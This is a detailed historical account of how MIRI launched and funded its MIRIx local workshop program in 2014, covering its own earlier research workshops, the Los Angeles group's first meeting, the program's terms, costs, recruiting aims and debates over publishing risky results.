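# The launch of MIRIx in 2014: how MIRI designed and funded its local workshop program

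## MIRI's own research workshops, November 2012 to May 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a program called MIRIx that paid the expenses of research workshops other people organized in their own cities. MIRI announced the program on 29 May 2014, after a group in Los Angeles had held a similar workshop, and ended it in 2024. MIRI had run seven research workshops itself in the eighteen months before the announcement.

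MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. For its first four years, Eliezer Yudkowsky was its only researcher. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, most of its effort was going into outreach by 2006. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and published long series of essays for general readers. The outreach was about the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, which MIRI expected to be the most significant event in human history and wanted to go well. It called the kind of machine it hoped for "Friendly AI", which MIRI (2013) defined in an April 2013 strategy post as a stably self-improving AI with humane values. "Stably" means that a system that rewrites its own code should still have the same goals afterward.

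### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI's shift from outreach to research began in mid-2012, when Singularity University, a Californian education company, offered to buy the Summit. MIRI provisionally decided to cut its outreach if the deal went through, according to the outreach part of its *2013 in Review*. The deal closed that December. MIRI changed its name to avoid being confused with the buyer (MIRI, 2013), and it handed its courses in rational thinking to a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a future "Friendly AI team". In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that twelve years of building a movement had produced a large enough pool of possible researchers, and that it was time to pivot to research.

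The strategy post of April 2013 added two reasons for doing less outreach. MIRI doubted that more of it would achieve much, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with more prestige than MIRI had. Within research, MIRI chose mathematics over forecasting and strategy and over the philosophy of Friendly AI. It thought good work of either kind was hard to buy, because few people had the background, whereas a crisply stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right training, whether or not that person cared about AI. MIRI supported this with an anecdote about Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who had read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online. MIRI gave these practical reasons for its choice but did not argue that the mathematical problems mattered more than the philosophical ones, which it hoped to turn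 into mathematics in time.

### The problems

Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Benja Fallenstein, a regular participant, illustrated it in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) with the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). Finding each larger pair should make a reasoner very slightly more confident, but it is unclear what probability to start from. According to Fallenstein, the best earlier proposal, by Abram Demski of the University of Southern California, gave the wrong answer in a simple case. If a system learns that some property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100, it should assign a probability of 0.9 to the property holding for an arbitrary number in that range, but Demski's method assigned about 0.5.

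Decision theory is the study of what it means to choose well. MIRI was interested in cases that the standard rules handle badly, where someone else can predict the choice or read the program that makes it. The classic example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor has decided how much money to put in two boxes based on which box or boxes it expects the chooser to take.

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent that acts only on what it can prove is considering whether to build a successor. To approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. In the discussion under *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein described one such scheme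 in which an agent can construct a successor with a weaker theory but not one with its own. Each generation would then have a weaker theory than the one before. MIRI called agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents.

### How the workshops ran

MIRI held the first workshop, in November 2012, mostly to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of a significant result within a week, but Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google got one. By Tarski's theorem, a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The four found a way around this by giving sentences probabilities instead of truth values. A system can then make accurate statements about its own probabilities, up to an arbitrarily small error. Their proof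 was non-constructive, meaning it showed that such an assignment exists but gave no way to compute it. The participants guessed that the work would fill one to three papers.

Building on that success, MIRI proposed further workshops for 2013, each with four to eight people and costing about $5,000. It preferred them to hiring for the time being because small workshops with varied formats and participants were a cheap way to learn how to produce this sort of research. The $5,000 was a forecast, and three of the four workshops that followed the post were larger than MIRI had assumed. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky described the strategy behind the workshops as bringing together people who could map the theoretical problems and finding the money to fund them.

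The dates, numbers and topics below come from *Research Workshops*, MIRI's list of these events, except for the May 2014 topics, which come from its announcement of that workshop (MIRI, 2014).

| Dates | Place | Participants | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Löbian obstacle |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Several problems at once |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Löbian obstacle, logical uncertainty |
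| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Logical uncertainty, self-reflective agents |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Logical uncertainty, Löbian obstacle |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Decision theory, tiling agents |

Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address. These took up a good part of a one-week workshop, but they were necessary because MIRI invited people who did not yet know the material.

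For the April workshop, MIRI gathered as many people as it could and had them try as many problems as possible, to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. Only five of the twelve participants stayed for all three weeks. Participants made the most progress on the probabilistic treatment of truth from November, an approach of Fallenstein's to the Löbian obstacle, and Patrick LaVictoire's work on cooperation between programs. LaVictoire's work concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. The proof uses Löb's theorem, the same result that blocks trust in a successor.

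The later workshops of 2013 lasted only a week each and had narrower topics. Muehlhauser judged that the July workshop made less progress per day than April's. July's main result was a negative one about reasoners that learn from examples in mathematics. Such a reasoner can be designed to become certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property", where a computer can check the property number by number. The participants proved that a reasoner designed this way can end up giving probability zero to true statements of the next level of complexity, "for every number there is another such that...". The twin prime conjecture has that form. In September the participants extended LaVictoire's work and made some headway in formalizing updateless decision theory, one of the alternatives to standard decision theory that MIRI favored. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford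 hosted the November workshop, and the December workshop built on its results.

Writing up results took a long time. MIRI (2014) released the report on the July result only in December 2014, seventeen months after the workshop. To shorten the process, participants in the December 2013 workshop tried writing during the workshop and in the days just after it, and produced seven short reports. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists them. One, by Fallenstein, constructs an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. This bears on whether a line of ever weaker successors must eventually end. When a reader questioned the report on logical uncertainty, its author replied that an error was quite possible because the writing had been rushed.

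### Who came, and what MIRI got from it

MIRI held the workshops and published descriptions of its research problems to find people to hire, expose more researchers to the problems, and make progress on them.

Thirty-five people filled the 55 places at the five workshops of 2013. Another seven attended only the first day of a workshop. Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD, nine of those in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held university posts as assistant professors or above. Nearly all were under 30 and had published little. Judging by the names on MIRI's list, 21 of the 35 came to just one workshop, while Fallenstein came to four and Yudkowsky to all five.

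MIRI put an application form online in June 2013 and received 227 serious applications by the end of the year, not counting spam and people who plainly could not do mathematical research. It had decided on about 180 of them and judged 60 applicants promising, about a third of those decided, while it was still processing the other 47. Of the 60, 23 attended a workshop in 2013, and about half of those had had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

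That left 37 promising applicants who had not been to a workshop. MIRI liked them but did not have room for them. The four workshops from July onward had 43 places, and 20 of those went to people who had already attended at least one. The other 23 went to first-timers, which matches the number of applicants who attended, so the form had probably become the usual way in for newcomers.

MIRI (2014) announced in March that it had hired two workshop participants, Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had been its only full-time researcher at the end of 2013, so this tripled the research staff. Soares studied much of MIRI's list of recommended courses while working at Google, attended the December workshop and, as he recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, received a job offer soon after. Fallenstein had been a MIRI research associate since December 2012 and attended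 the April workshop two months before the form existed, so only Soares could have come through it.

Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. But MIRI had hardly tried to publish such work before, and he added that Yudkowsky alone had done far more unpublished research in those years than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. The workshops produced the papers on probabilistic truth and on cooperation between programs, as well as the seven December reports. The April workshop also led Yudkowsky to heavily revise a paper on tiling agents.

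First-time participants were happy that they had come (their median answer was 8.5 out of 10), but Muehlhauser wrote that exposing people to the problems had led to less independent work than he had hoped. He concluded that MIRI needed more experienced participants, who would know the related results and the formal tools, have better research habits, and be practiced at writing for peer review. MIRI also needed to write more clearly, because the strong researchers he approached complained most often that the work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

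Muehlhauser also thought that a broad community could do much of the research without ever calling it Friendly AI, and he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But the people who had contributed most thought about the problems with Friendly AI in mind. Others, he said, could work all day on something very close to what MIRI cared about and produce nothing useful to it. If he was right, even good mathematicians with well-posed problems had to learn to think with Friendly AI in mind, which a two-day tutorial may not teach. These are Muehlhauser's own judgments of a program he ran, from a review he called personal and qualitative, and he did not measure how much independent work the participants went on to do.

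### The veterans' workshop of May 2014

MIRI planned to vary the workshop format in 2014. In February it announced that all nine participants in the May workshop would be veterans, its word for people who had followed the research for a long time. All nine had attended at least one earlier workshop, and they included the four from November 2012 and both new hires. In March Muehlhauser told supporters that this was an experiment, and that the group could get to the unsolved questions sooner with nobody to bring up to speed. By June MIRI had concluded that newcomers found it hard to contribute, and MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reserved the year's remaining workshops mostly or solely for veterans.

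The first report from the May workshop came out on 30 May, less than three weeks after the workshop ended. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon of Stanford consider an agent that is unsure which preferences are the right ones. If the agent averages the candidate utility functions, weighting each by its probability, the result depends on the scale of each function, which is arbitrary. Multiplying one function's values by a thousand leaves the preferences it describes unchanged but makes it dominate the average, which is why the report is titled "Loudness".

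MIRI held no other research workshop in 2014, so nobody attended a MIRI research workshop for the first time that year. In its review of 2014, MIRI explained that it held no more because it wanted its researchers to write up existing results and to spend more time on recruiting.

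## The Los Angeles workshop and MIRI's offer, April to June 2014

While MIRI was preparing its veterans' workshop for May 2014, a group in Los Angeles organized a workshop on the same problems and opened it to anyone. The group's members belonged to the local meetup of LessWrong, a discussion site that MIRI ran, and some had attended MIRI's workshops. One of them, Abram Demski, had taken part in the July 2013 workshop and written up its main result. Another member, Scott Garrabrant, posted the invitation, *Southern California FAI Workshop*, on 20 April (Garrabrant, 2014; "FAI" stands for Friendly AI). He explained that the group had decided to do research together and was modeling the day on MIRI's workshops, but had no other affiliation with MIRI.

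The workshop took place on Saturday, 26 April, at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. Garrabrant linked to five papers from MIRI's workshops and asked people to look at one or two beforehand. Attendees would need no experience in artificial intelligence but probably some in mathematics. He encouraged people who felt under-qualified to come anyway, because they were unlikely to hold anyone back. MIRI paid for the food.

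Garrabrant also wrote that the group would try to respect MIRI's guidelines for research that lowers existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) rather than raising it. Questions about making a reasoning system fast enough for the real world were therefore off topic. When a reader asked whether MIRI had written these guidelines down, Demski said he did not believe so. As he understood the policy, researchers should think hard about whether publishing a result would raise or lower the risk. As a first approximation, they should not publish ideas useful for AI in general, but could publish ideas that helped only with Friendly AI. The reader objected that someone with an exciting idea has a strong motive to decide that it is safe, so thinking hard might not be enough.

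Nine people came, and two more had scheduling conflicts. According to Garrabrant's *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* (2014), they stayed on topic for nearly all of the seven hours from ten to five and then had dinner, again at MIRI's expense. Garrabrant wrote that they spent most of the time on assigning probabilities to logical statements. A participant remembered dividing the time equally among three topics:

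- getting around Löb's theorem with a notion of truth weaker than provability;
- adapting Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors simple explanations, to logical statements, as Demski had tried to do;
- correcting a set of probabilities that contradict each other.

Garrabrant replied that the last two both fell under his description, and that "majority" might have been a better word than "most".

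### Correcting probabilities by projection

The third topic produced the day's main idea. Suppose a reasoner assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every statement in a formal language. The assignment is coherent if it matches some probability distribution over the consistent ways of labeling every statement true or false. This puts constraints on the numbers. For example, logically equivalent statements must have equal probabilities, and if exactly one of three statements is true, their probabilities must add up to 1. A reasoner that has not yet noticed how its statements are connected will violate some of these constraints, and the group wanted a rule for correcting its probabilities.

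They treated an assignment as a point in a space with one dimension for each statement. The constraints are linear equations, so the points that satisfy all of them form a flat surface (an affine subspace). Projecting an incoherent assignment at a right angle onto this surface gives the nearest point on it, which seemed to be the coherent assignment closest to the original. No program can compute that point exactly, but the group saw that a program could get ever closer to it through a series of small corrections. They planned to start with a probability of 1/2 for every statement and study the coherent assignment that resulted.

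The idea fails in a case with only three statements, exactly one of which is true. If their probabilities are x, y and z, coherence requires

x + y + z = 1,

which describes a plane in three-dimensional space. Suppose the reasoner starts at (1, 1, 0), certain that the first two statements are true and the third is false. These numbers add up to 2, which is 1 too many. The direction at right angles to the plane is (1, 1, 1), so projecting onto it means subtracting the same amount from each number, here 1/3:

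(1, 1, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3).

The new numbers add up to 1, but a probability can't be −1/3. The coherent assignments are only the triangular part of the plane where no number is negative, and the projection can land outside it.

Garrabrant noticed this only after spending most of the next day writing up the idea, and concluded that it was a dead end. A reader suggested projecting onto the triangle instead, for which fast methods exist, and asked why dividing each number by the total was not enough. In this example both methods give (1/2, 1/2, 0). The replies explained why neither suggestion rescued the idea. The real problem has infinitely many dimensions, so the fast methods might not apply, and nobody saw how to reach the triangle by small corrections. Dividing by the total works only when the probabilities have to add up to 1. It fails for three equivalent statements,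 which need x = y = z, because unequal numbers stay unequal when divided by their total.

The workshop produced no new mathematics, which did not surprise Garrabrant. He still considered it a success because turnout was higher than he had expected, several mathematically minded people had met the problems for the first time, and the participants had set up an email list and wanted to do more. The other participant wrote that nobody took a break all day and that the hosts went on discussing the third topic for seven hours after the official end. That participant claimed to know little mathematics and went home excited about it. These accounts come from two of the nine people there, one of them an organizer, and were written within days of the event.

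### The name

Garrabrant first called the event a "Mini-MIRI Workshop". Alex Mennen, whom MIRI later listed as the contact for the Los Angeles group, commented that the title was wrong for an event with no affiliation to MIRI and suggested "Mini-FAI Workshop". Garrabrant changed it. Demski later recalled that MIRI had also asked the organizers not to use the name, because it implied that MIRI was running the workshops, and had suggested "MIRIx" by analogy with TEDx.

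TED, an organization known for its conferences of short talks, gives local organizers a free license to run their own events under the name TEDx. The "x" means that the local organizer, not TED, is responsible for the event.

The two accounts are compatible. Mennen's comment explains why the title changed before the April workshop, and MIRI's request explains the later name. Garrabrant still used the name "SoCal FAI Workshop" in the week after the event, so the group probably adopted "MIRIx" in May. Neither account shows whether MIRI was already planning a program when it suggested the name. But MIRI had paid for the food in April, so it was supporting an independent workshop before it had a program to do so.

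### The offer of 29 May

On 29 May, MIRI announced that it would offer the same support to other groups. It would fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers (who use tools such as logic and probability theory) who wanted to organize their own Friendly AI workshops, because its research problems came from these fields. MIRI did not require organizers to have a degree or an academic post, and it did not restrict whom they could invite.

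MIRI then described the range of events that organizers could choose from. They could gather some friends to read and discuss MIRI's papers, eat snacks, write on whiteboards and go out to dinner, or they could go as far as running a workshop of several days that pursued one approach to one problem. The Los Angeles workshop was closer to the informal gathering, although it had lasted a full day and its participants had tried to find something new.

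The last paragraph began with a link to an application for funding. MIRI added that in some cases it could send a research fellow to a group's first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions, or have the fellow do so over Skype. MIRI had only three research fellows at the time, so it had good reason not to promise this to everyone. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser had also concluded that MIRI's researchers should not organize events or do other work that operations staff could do.

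MIRI gave a few more terms on its program page. The surviving copy dates from after the program ended in 2024, and MIRI had edited it by then. An earlier version had "Friendly AI workshops" where this copy has only "workshops". Much of the text still matches the announcement almost word for word, but some of the rest may be later than 2014. MIRI offered to reimburse organizers for their expenses but did not mention paying anyone for their time. Organizers only had to apply, and MIRI would then work out the details with them and send some tips on organizing a workshop. Its stated reasons for funding the workshops had to do with recruiting and with getting more people to think about the problems.

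MIRI did not name a sum or an upper limit, a deadline, a minimum number of participants, or a required result in either text. It had no rule about university affiliation, so groups could apply with or without one. It also left out the guidelines on risky research that the Los Angeles group had tried to follow. These omissions made it easy to apply, but an organizer could not tell from the published terms which expenses MIRI would refuse to cover.

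Advice from LaVictoire, who did not yet work at MIRI, gives some idea of what the tips may have been like. In *MIRIxVancouver workshop*, a thread that Evan started in September 2014, Andrew McKnight passed on LaVictoire's suggestions for hosting a workshop. An organizer should message "Luke M" (presumably Muehlhauser) for help, gather at least four people (which was not a condition of MIRI's funding), and begin with one weekend, from noon to five. The host should provide snacks, whiteboards and space for subgroups. Participants should brainstorm topics, form working groups, take frequent breaks and finish with a "silly ritual". LaVictoire's general advice was that a group hoping to meet every month should start well, choose topics that interested its members, and begin at as basic a level as they needed.

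### What a group could read

For background, groups could use *Recommended Courses for MIRI Math Researchers*, a page by Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, that had been online since March 2013. Helm recommended textbooks and university courses in subjects including set theory, logic, computability, cognitive science, functional programming, numerical analysis and quantum computing. About a dozen people contacted MIRI about the page in 2013, and it drew more unique views that year than MIRI's donation page. But it was a plan for months or years of private study, so a group meeting on a Saturday would have had to pick out the parts it needed for a particular paper.

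On 6 November 2014, more than five months after the offer, MIRI (2014) replaced Helm's list with one better suited to them, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, by Soares. Helm had listed subjects that seemed useful for Friendly AI research in general, whereas Soares included only what people needed to understand MIRI's current work. He dropped machine learning, numerical analysis, quantum computing and functional programming. For each research area he listed papers and reports by MIRI and others, in roughly the order to read them. One reader, who had once tried to read MIRI's research without knowing where to start, found the ordering especially useful. Someone also sent the guide to a mailing list for MIRIx workshops.

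Soares wrote in the guide that perhaps the shortest path to a job as a MIRI researcher was to study the material, attend the nearest MIRIx workshop a few times, and then go to one or two of MIRI's own workshops and show an ability to contribute there.

A reader who was trying to build a general AI as a hobby objected to the guide's narrow scope, calling it a serious mistake to leave out the theory and practice of existing AI. The reader argued that real programs depend on simplifications, and that a theory of safe AI is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions. Soares replied with an analogy to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described a procedure that would play perfect chess given enough computing power. Shannon needed to know computer science for this, but not the tricks of the chess programs of his day. Practical knowledge became essential later, in the half century before a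 computer beat Garry Kasparov. Soares thought Friendly AI was still at Shannon's stage, because nobody could yet define "friendly" precisely.

A third reader found this persuasive up to a point, but noted that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess. If practical research showed that MIRI's usual model of rational choice was wrong, theorists who had not followed that research could waste years using it. Soares agreed that knowledge of modern AI was an asset and said only that people did not need it to understand MIRI's current work. That modest claim is a reasonable basis for a reading list, but it does not settle whether MIRI had chosen the right problems. Soares did not argue in the guide that it had, and he wrote the guide for readers already willing to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt.

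### The money

The cost of MIRIx is unknown. In its mid-2014 plan, MIRI wrote that it would continue to fund independent workshops through the program but gave no budget for them. In his review of 2014, Muehlhauser reported that MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in contributions that year, but he gave no figure for MIRIx either.

MIRI named MIRIx as one of its achievements in its tax filing for 2014, which Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces, but did not list the program's expenses separately. Conferences and meetings made up $21,066 of MIRI's $947,787 in total expenses, or about 2%. If MIRI entered all of its MIRIx reimbursements there, the program cost very little, since the same line probably also had to cover at least part of MIRI's own workshop in May. But the itemized program expenses add up to about $72,000 less than the program total, so some MIRIx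 expenses could be in the remainder. The only grant in the filing is $20,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which suggests that MIRI did not treat its payments to MIRIx groups as grants.

The 2015 filing does not separate the cost of MIRIx from that of other events. Civic Intelligence lists $309,926 in spending on conferences and meetings for that year, almost fifteen times the 2014 figure. In 2015 MIRI held six summer workshops and sponsored a three-week fellows program as well as the MIRIx events, and any of these could account for much of the increase.

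### The second Los Angeles meeting

In April the Los Angeles group had planned to meet on the first Saturday of every month, starting in June. It met a week later, on 14 June, in the same building. The organizers announced this as the "second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting", which made the April workshop the first MIRIx meeting, although it had taken place a month before the program existed.

The organizers reused much of the April invitation, including the paragraph on MIRI's guidelines, the advice about mathematical experience and the note that MIRI would provide the food, but dropped the statement that the group had no affiliation with MIRI. They expected to concentrate on how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements and to statements about its own probabilities. One of the organizers had recent results to share. They ended by suggesting that people outside Los Angeles consider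 hosting their own MIRIx event, and linked to more information.

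## Why MIRI paid for workshops it did not run

In its announcement, MIRI gave a single broad purpose for MIRIx, which was to support Friendly AI research around the world. On the program page, MIRI gave three more specific reasons for funding the workshops:

- It wanted more people to know about AI safety problems and think about them.
- It wanted to identify more researchers to invite to its own workshops.
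- It wanted to identify researchers to hire.

MIRI may not have put it this way in 2014. The page survives in two copies, one with the notice that the program had ended and one that MIRI marked as obsolete. In both, MIRI recommends a guide for MIRIx groups that it published in 2019, so neither copy is older than that. An undated notice on Meetup, a site for organizing local gatherings, includes one sentence from an earlier version, about whom the program was for. MIRI's strategic plan of June 2014 and its review of that year are better evidence that recruiting was a motive from the start.

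The program page lists three purposes for the workshops, but it leaves out one aim of MIRI's own workshops in 2013, which was to make progress on the problems. MIRI allowed groups to attempt new research, but a group could serve all three purposes without finding anything new. The Los Angeles workshop of April 2014 had already met that standard.

The second reason, finding people to invite, fits MIRI's difficulty in choosing participants for its own workshops. It had more promising applicants than places, and it could learn little from an application form about how a person works with others on an unsolved problem. It could presumably learn more from a few Saturdays in a local group, if the organizer or a visiting research fellow reported back.

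### The plan of June 2014

MIRI published its strategic plan on 11 June, thirteen days after announcing MIRIx. Its top goals for the next six to twelve months were to produce more research, recruit more researchers and raise the money for both. MIRI listed MIRIx under the recruiting goal.

MIRI based the plan on its finding that newcomers struggled at its workshops. It thought they needed better tutorials and more time with the problems before they could contribute much to cutting-edge research. It therefore left new results to the veterans, to individual researchers who would visit for a few days to work on a specific problem they already knew, and to its own researchers, who would get more time to themselves.

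For everyone else, MIRI listed eight things it was doing or might do, including MIRIx, and said it would try many of them to see which helped most with recruiting. It planned to publish an overview of its research agenda and to give tutorials in many cities, perhaps with one- or two-day workshops just for teaching and questions. It would release Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays as a book, because it had found that the people who contributed most had read them. It would keep funding SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented high-school students, and it was discussing a collaboration with UC Berkeley. It might also advertise in mathematics and computer science magazines, or offer cash prizes, such as one for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle.

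In the same few weeks, MIRI reserved its own workshops for veterans and paid for other people's workshops for newcomers. The two decisions were consistent. Teaching newcomers at a research workshop in Berkeley took time from the few people who could otherwise have been proving results, while teaching them in someone's living room in another city cost MIRI little more than snacks and dinner.

MIRI's experience in 2013 gave some reason to doubt that this would work, since exposing people to the problems had led to less independent research than MIRI had hoped. A group that met every month could give its members more time than a one-week workshop did, but MIRI thought newcomers lacked good teaching as well as time.

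MIRI thought that most of its recruiting activities would also help create a research field, but it planned to put recruiting first where there was a steep tradeoff between the two. It argued that people do Friendly AI research best as a full-time career with few distractions, and that MIRI was then the only place offering such jobs.

That argument is weaker for someone like a professor who would never leave a university for MIRI but might still solve a problem or pass it on to students. Muehlhauser himself had written a few months earlier that a broad community could do much of the research. Under the rule, such a professor mattered less to MIRI than a graduate student willing to move to Berkeley. The argument also implies that a group meeting on Saturdays is a poor place to do the research, which may be why MIRI did not count research progress among its reasons for paying.

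Muehlhauser described the purpose in much the same way in MIRI's review of 2014, which he wrote early the next year. MIRI had started 2014 with several open problems and very few people to work on them. It spent most of its research effort that year on attracting people and making the material easier to learn, which was the main reason for MIRIx, the agenda overview and Soares's research guide. Muehlhauser called MIRIx "a key component of our prospecting and development pipeline". Prospecting meant finding candidates and development meant preparing them, with hiring as the last step. Fundraisers use the same terms for donors, as MIRI had in its June plan.

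Muehlhauser added that the research program had grown less than he had wanted, mostly because MIRI did not have enough staff to start new recruiting efforts. This suggests another practical advantage of MIRIx, although he did not make the connection himself. A local organizer found the room, date and participants, so MIRI's staff only had to approve expenses and give advice. Even that took staff time, and MIRI eventually contracted James Cook, a MIRIx participant, to help look after and expand the program.

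### How much MIRI gave away

MIRIx decentralized MIRI's workshops more than its research. Organizers chose where and when to meet, whom to invite and what to discuss, but MIRI defined the research problems, wrote most of the papers on them and decided whom to invite to Berkeley and whom to hire. For its own workshops in the summer of 2015, it invited many of the people showing promise in MIRIx groups. It also began to pay particularly productive participants to do part-time research from home on its agenda.

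MIRI also controlled the main place to discuss results. In late 2014 it opened an online forum for technical research on Friendly AI, which Fallenstein's *Welcome!* (2014) introduced. The forum was for all such research, whether or not it was connected to MIRI, and anyone could read it. But only invited people could post or comment, and MIRI did not expect to accept contributions from others until early 2015 at the soonest. A MIRIx group with a new result could put it on LessWrong or its own website, where fewer people able to judge it might see it.

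Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript from October 2013, that a Friendly AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", but he expected that whoever built one would need to have worked from the ground up with far more concern for safety than existing AI projects showed. He wanted a community of people who did research themselves, rather than one that influenced others, and preferred to leave community growth to the Center for Applied Rationality as far as possible. MIRIx was a compromise because MIRI paid for community growth but tied it to its own research problems.

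At least one MIRIx workshop contributed to the agenda. MIRI hosted it with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to develop the technical agenda for AI safety. The participants included Christiano, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and Katja Grace of MIRI. They proposed research ideas, commented on topics already in the agenda and discussed how to set an agenda. They were established researchers, and several already worked on the subject professionally, so the workshop is weak evidence of how much influence an ordinary local group had.

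MIRI later argued for more independence in its 2019 guide for MIRIx groups, the *Alignment Research Field Guide*. The guide compared the alignment problem (roughly what MIRI had earlier called Friendly AI) to a solid iron cube one meter on a side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so about 150 people should be strong enough to lift it, but only about ten can stand around it. MIRIx groups were supposed to let more people work on the problem. MIRI wrote that it did not want to be the "bottleneck or authority" on how people should think about it, and that a hundred bright people should not all ask the same questions from the same assumptions. In 2014, MIRI had given organizers a great deal of freedom but had not asked them to use it to pursue different questions or start from different assumptions.

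### Results that might be dangerous

The workshops' independence carried a risk that MIRI had worried about for years. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post from when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, lists trustworthiness among the qualities team members would need, because most of their work would concern the design of AI systems in general and could do more harm if it reached people who cared less about safety. MIRI could choose its own staff for trustworthiness, but MIRIx organizers could invite anyone.

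Because of this worry, Demski's rule of thumb for the Los Angeles workshop was to publish only what helped Friendly AI in particular. Squark, the commenter who had objected that excited people judge risk badly, had also asked Garrabrant's group what to do with an idea that was not safe to publish, such as whether to send it to a trusted mailing list. Demski did not answer that question. He had learned the policy when someone explained it at a MIRI workshop, so a group in which no one had attended one might not have known the policy existed.

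The rule was also hard to apply to logical uncertainty, the group's topic. A good method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements would help a Friendly AI, but it might also help any other system that has to reason with limited time. MIRI had nevertheless published work on the topic and invited others to join in, so anyone applying Demski's rule strictly would have had to question whether MIRI was complying with it.

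The question came up again in May, when someone started a public discussion group for technical work and invited the Los Angeles participants. A reader of *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* asked about the danger of a hobbyist building an AI that got out of control. The organizer agreed that the group would eventually need rules and that only selected people should see unsafe results. But the organizer thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, because most of the results would mainly help Friendly AI, more people needed to work on the problem, and most readers would be interested in Friendly AI anyway.

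Others doubted that there was any danger. One commenter pointed out that the research was about limiting an agent's behavior, not building one. Another compared the worry to Ernest Rutherford trying, decades too early, to control the eventual use of his discoveries in weapons. The best reply was that the danger would come from many small steps over decades. Nobody can prevent these steps, since other people will take the ones a careful researcher avoids, but researchers can choose which come sooner. This is a reason to choose topics carefully, and MIRI had already done some of that by choosing the problems for its groups.

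The risk that a MIRIx group would discover something dangerous was probably small in 2014. MIRI said in a different context that newcomers could rarely contribute at the cutting edge, and if so, they were also unlikely to make dangerous discoveries there. The risk would grow only if the groups did better than MIRI expected.

MIRI became more cautious about its own work in the following years. *2018 update: our new research directions* explained its decision to share less of its research by default. Yet in the field guide, published only a few months later, MIRI encouraged groups to write up any interesting mathematical result. The guide mentioned confidentiality once, as an example of a commitment groups could ask of their members, and gave no advice on how to recognize a result that might do harm.

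### Learning without an expert

The other doubt about MIRI's reasoning concerns teaching. A single visit or call from a research fellow could get a group started but could not provide the continued help that newcomers seemed to need, given MIRI's own finding about them. The tutorials in many cities might have done more, but Muehlhauser did not list any among MIRI's activities in his review of 2014.

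Some people felt they needed an expert before they had met. In the Vancouver thread that Evan started in September 2014, one person was interested in a workshop if Soares came and it covered the papers "I fake having read". Another wanted to attend "if I can understand the papers".

A group in Seattle had managed a month earlier because its organizer, Quinn Maurmann, could teach. Maurmann had prepared notes and problems on model theory (the study of the structures that make a set of axioms true), Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem, and the participants spent most of a weekend on them. They reached MIRI's paper on probabilistic truth only on Sunday afternoon and read half of it. John Salvatier, who attended, called the notes "basically critical". Maurmann also asked whether something like Löb's theorem holds for the logic in that paper, and worked out a week or two later why the idea was failing.

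Four people met in Waterloo, Ontario, in February 2015 to discuss three papers on logical uncertainty. Eisenstat (2015), who organized the meeting, wrote in *MIRIxUW workshop report* that the papers drew on logic, computability, two kinds of information theory and semidefinite programming, a branch of optimization. Eisenstat concluded that the group should help people learn logic first and offered to give lectures. The four also worked out the reason for one paper's measure of distance between probability assignments, and Eisenstat explained a flaw in a method closely related to one of the other papers.

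These groups needed a person who already knew logic and was willing to prepare more than they needed someone from MIRI. The Los Angeles group had Demski. MIRI's offer was addressed to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers, but it did nothing else to ensure that other groups would have such a person. The accounts also come mostly from organizers who could teach, and a group that gave up after one confusing afternoon would have had little reason to write about it.

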